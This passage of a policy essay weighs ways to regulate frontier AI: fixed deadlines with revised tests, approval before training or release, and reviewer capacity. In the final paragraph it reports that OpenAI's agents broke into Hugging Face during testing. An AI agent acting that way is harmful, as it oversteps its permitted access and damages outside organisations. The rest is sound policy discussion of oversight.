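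Another combination keeps the compliance date fixed and revises the standard on a schedule. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that risk management should be developed the way AI companies develop products, by releasing early and then improving. A government could apply this by requiring an imperfect set of tests from January 2028 and replacing it every six months.

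The main problem is that every revision is a chance to weaken the standard, and firms that expect a weaker standard may put off expensive work. Anthropic published three more editions of its policy within about three months of the February rewrite, according to its version list, but a company can change its own policy much faster than a legislature can change a law. A legislature could fix the duty and the date itself and let a technical agency update only the tests. It could also keep the old tests in force until the new ones are ready, so that a late revision doesn't extend the deadline.

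The strictest option is to require approval before a developer trains or releases a model. In its 2026 policy, Anthropic comes close to proposing this for the whole industry. It recommends that outside bodies decide which developers have to make a case for their systems' safety and whether each case is adequate, but it doesn't specify that they must decide before training or release.

Requiring approval before a model goes on sale shifts the burden of delay to the developer. If European standards are late under a fixed date, lawmakers come under pressure to postpone the duties, and systems stay on sale without having to meet them. If an approval is late, the model stays off the market, so the developer has a reason to hand over evidence quickly and to support a bigger budget for the regulator.

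The strongest objection is that there may be too few competent people to approve models. Europe's medical device certifiers built up a long queue even though they were assessing products that manufacturers had sold for years. There are far fewer frontier AI developers than device manufacturers, but reviewers would have to judge new abilities with immature tests. Each developer would also press them to hurry because its rivals were catching up, so some reviewers would probably approve models they did not understand.

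Choosing when to require approval is also difficult. Approval before release would have come too late for Hugging Face, because OpenAI's agents broke in during testing, but approval before training would come before anyone knew what the model could do. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company was strengthening its safeguards across all stages of training. A regulator could also spread its checks out, by approving the security arrangements before training starts and requiring tests at set points before the developer may continue. This would need more reviewers than a single approval, and they would have to work while the model was still changing.
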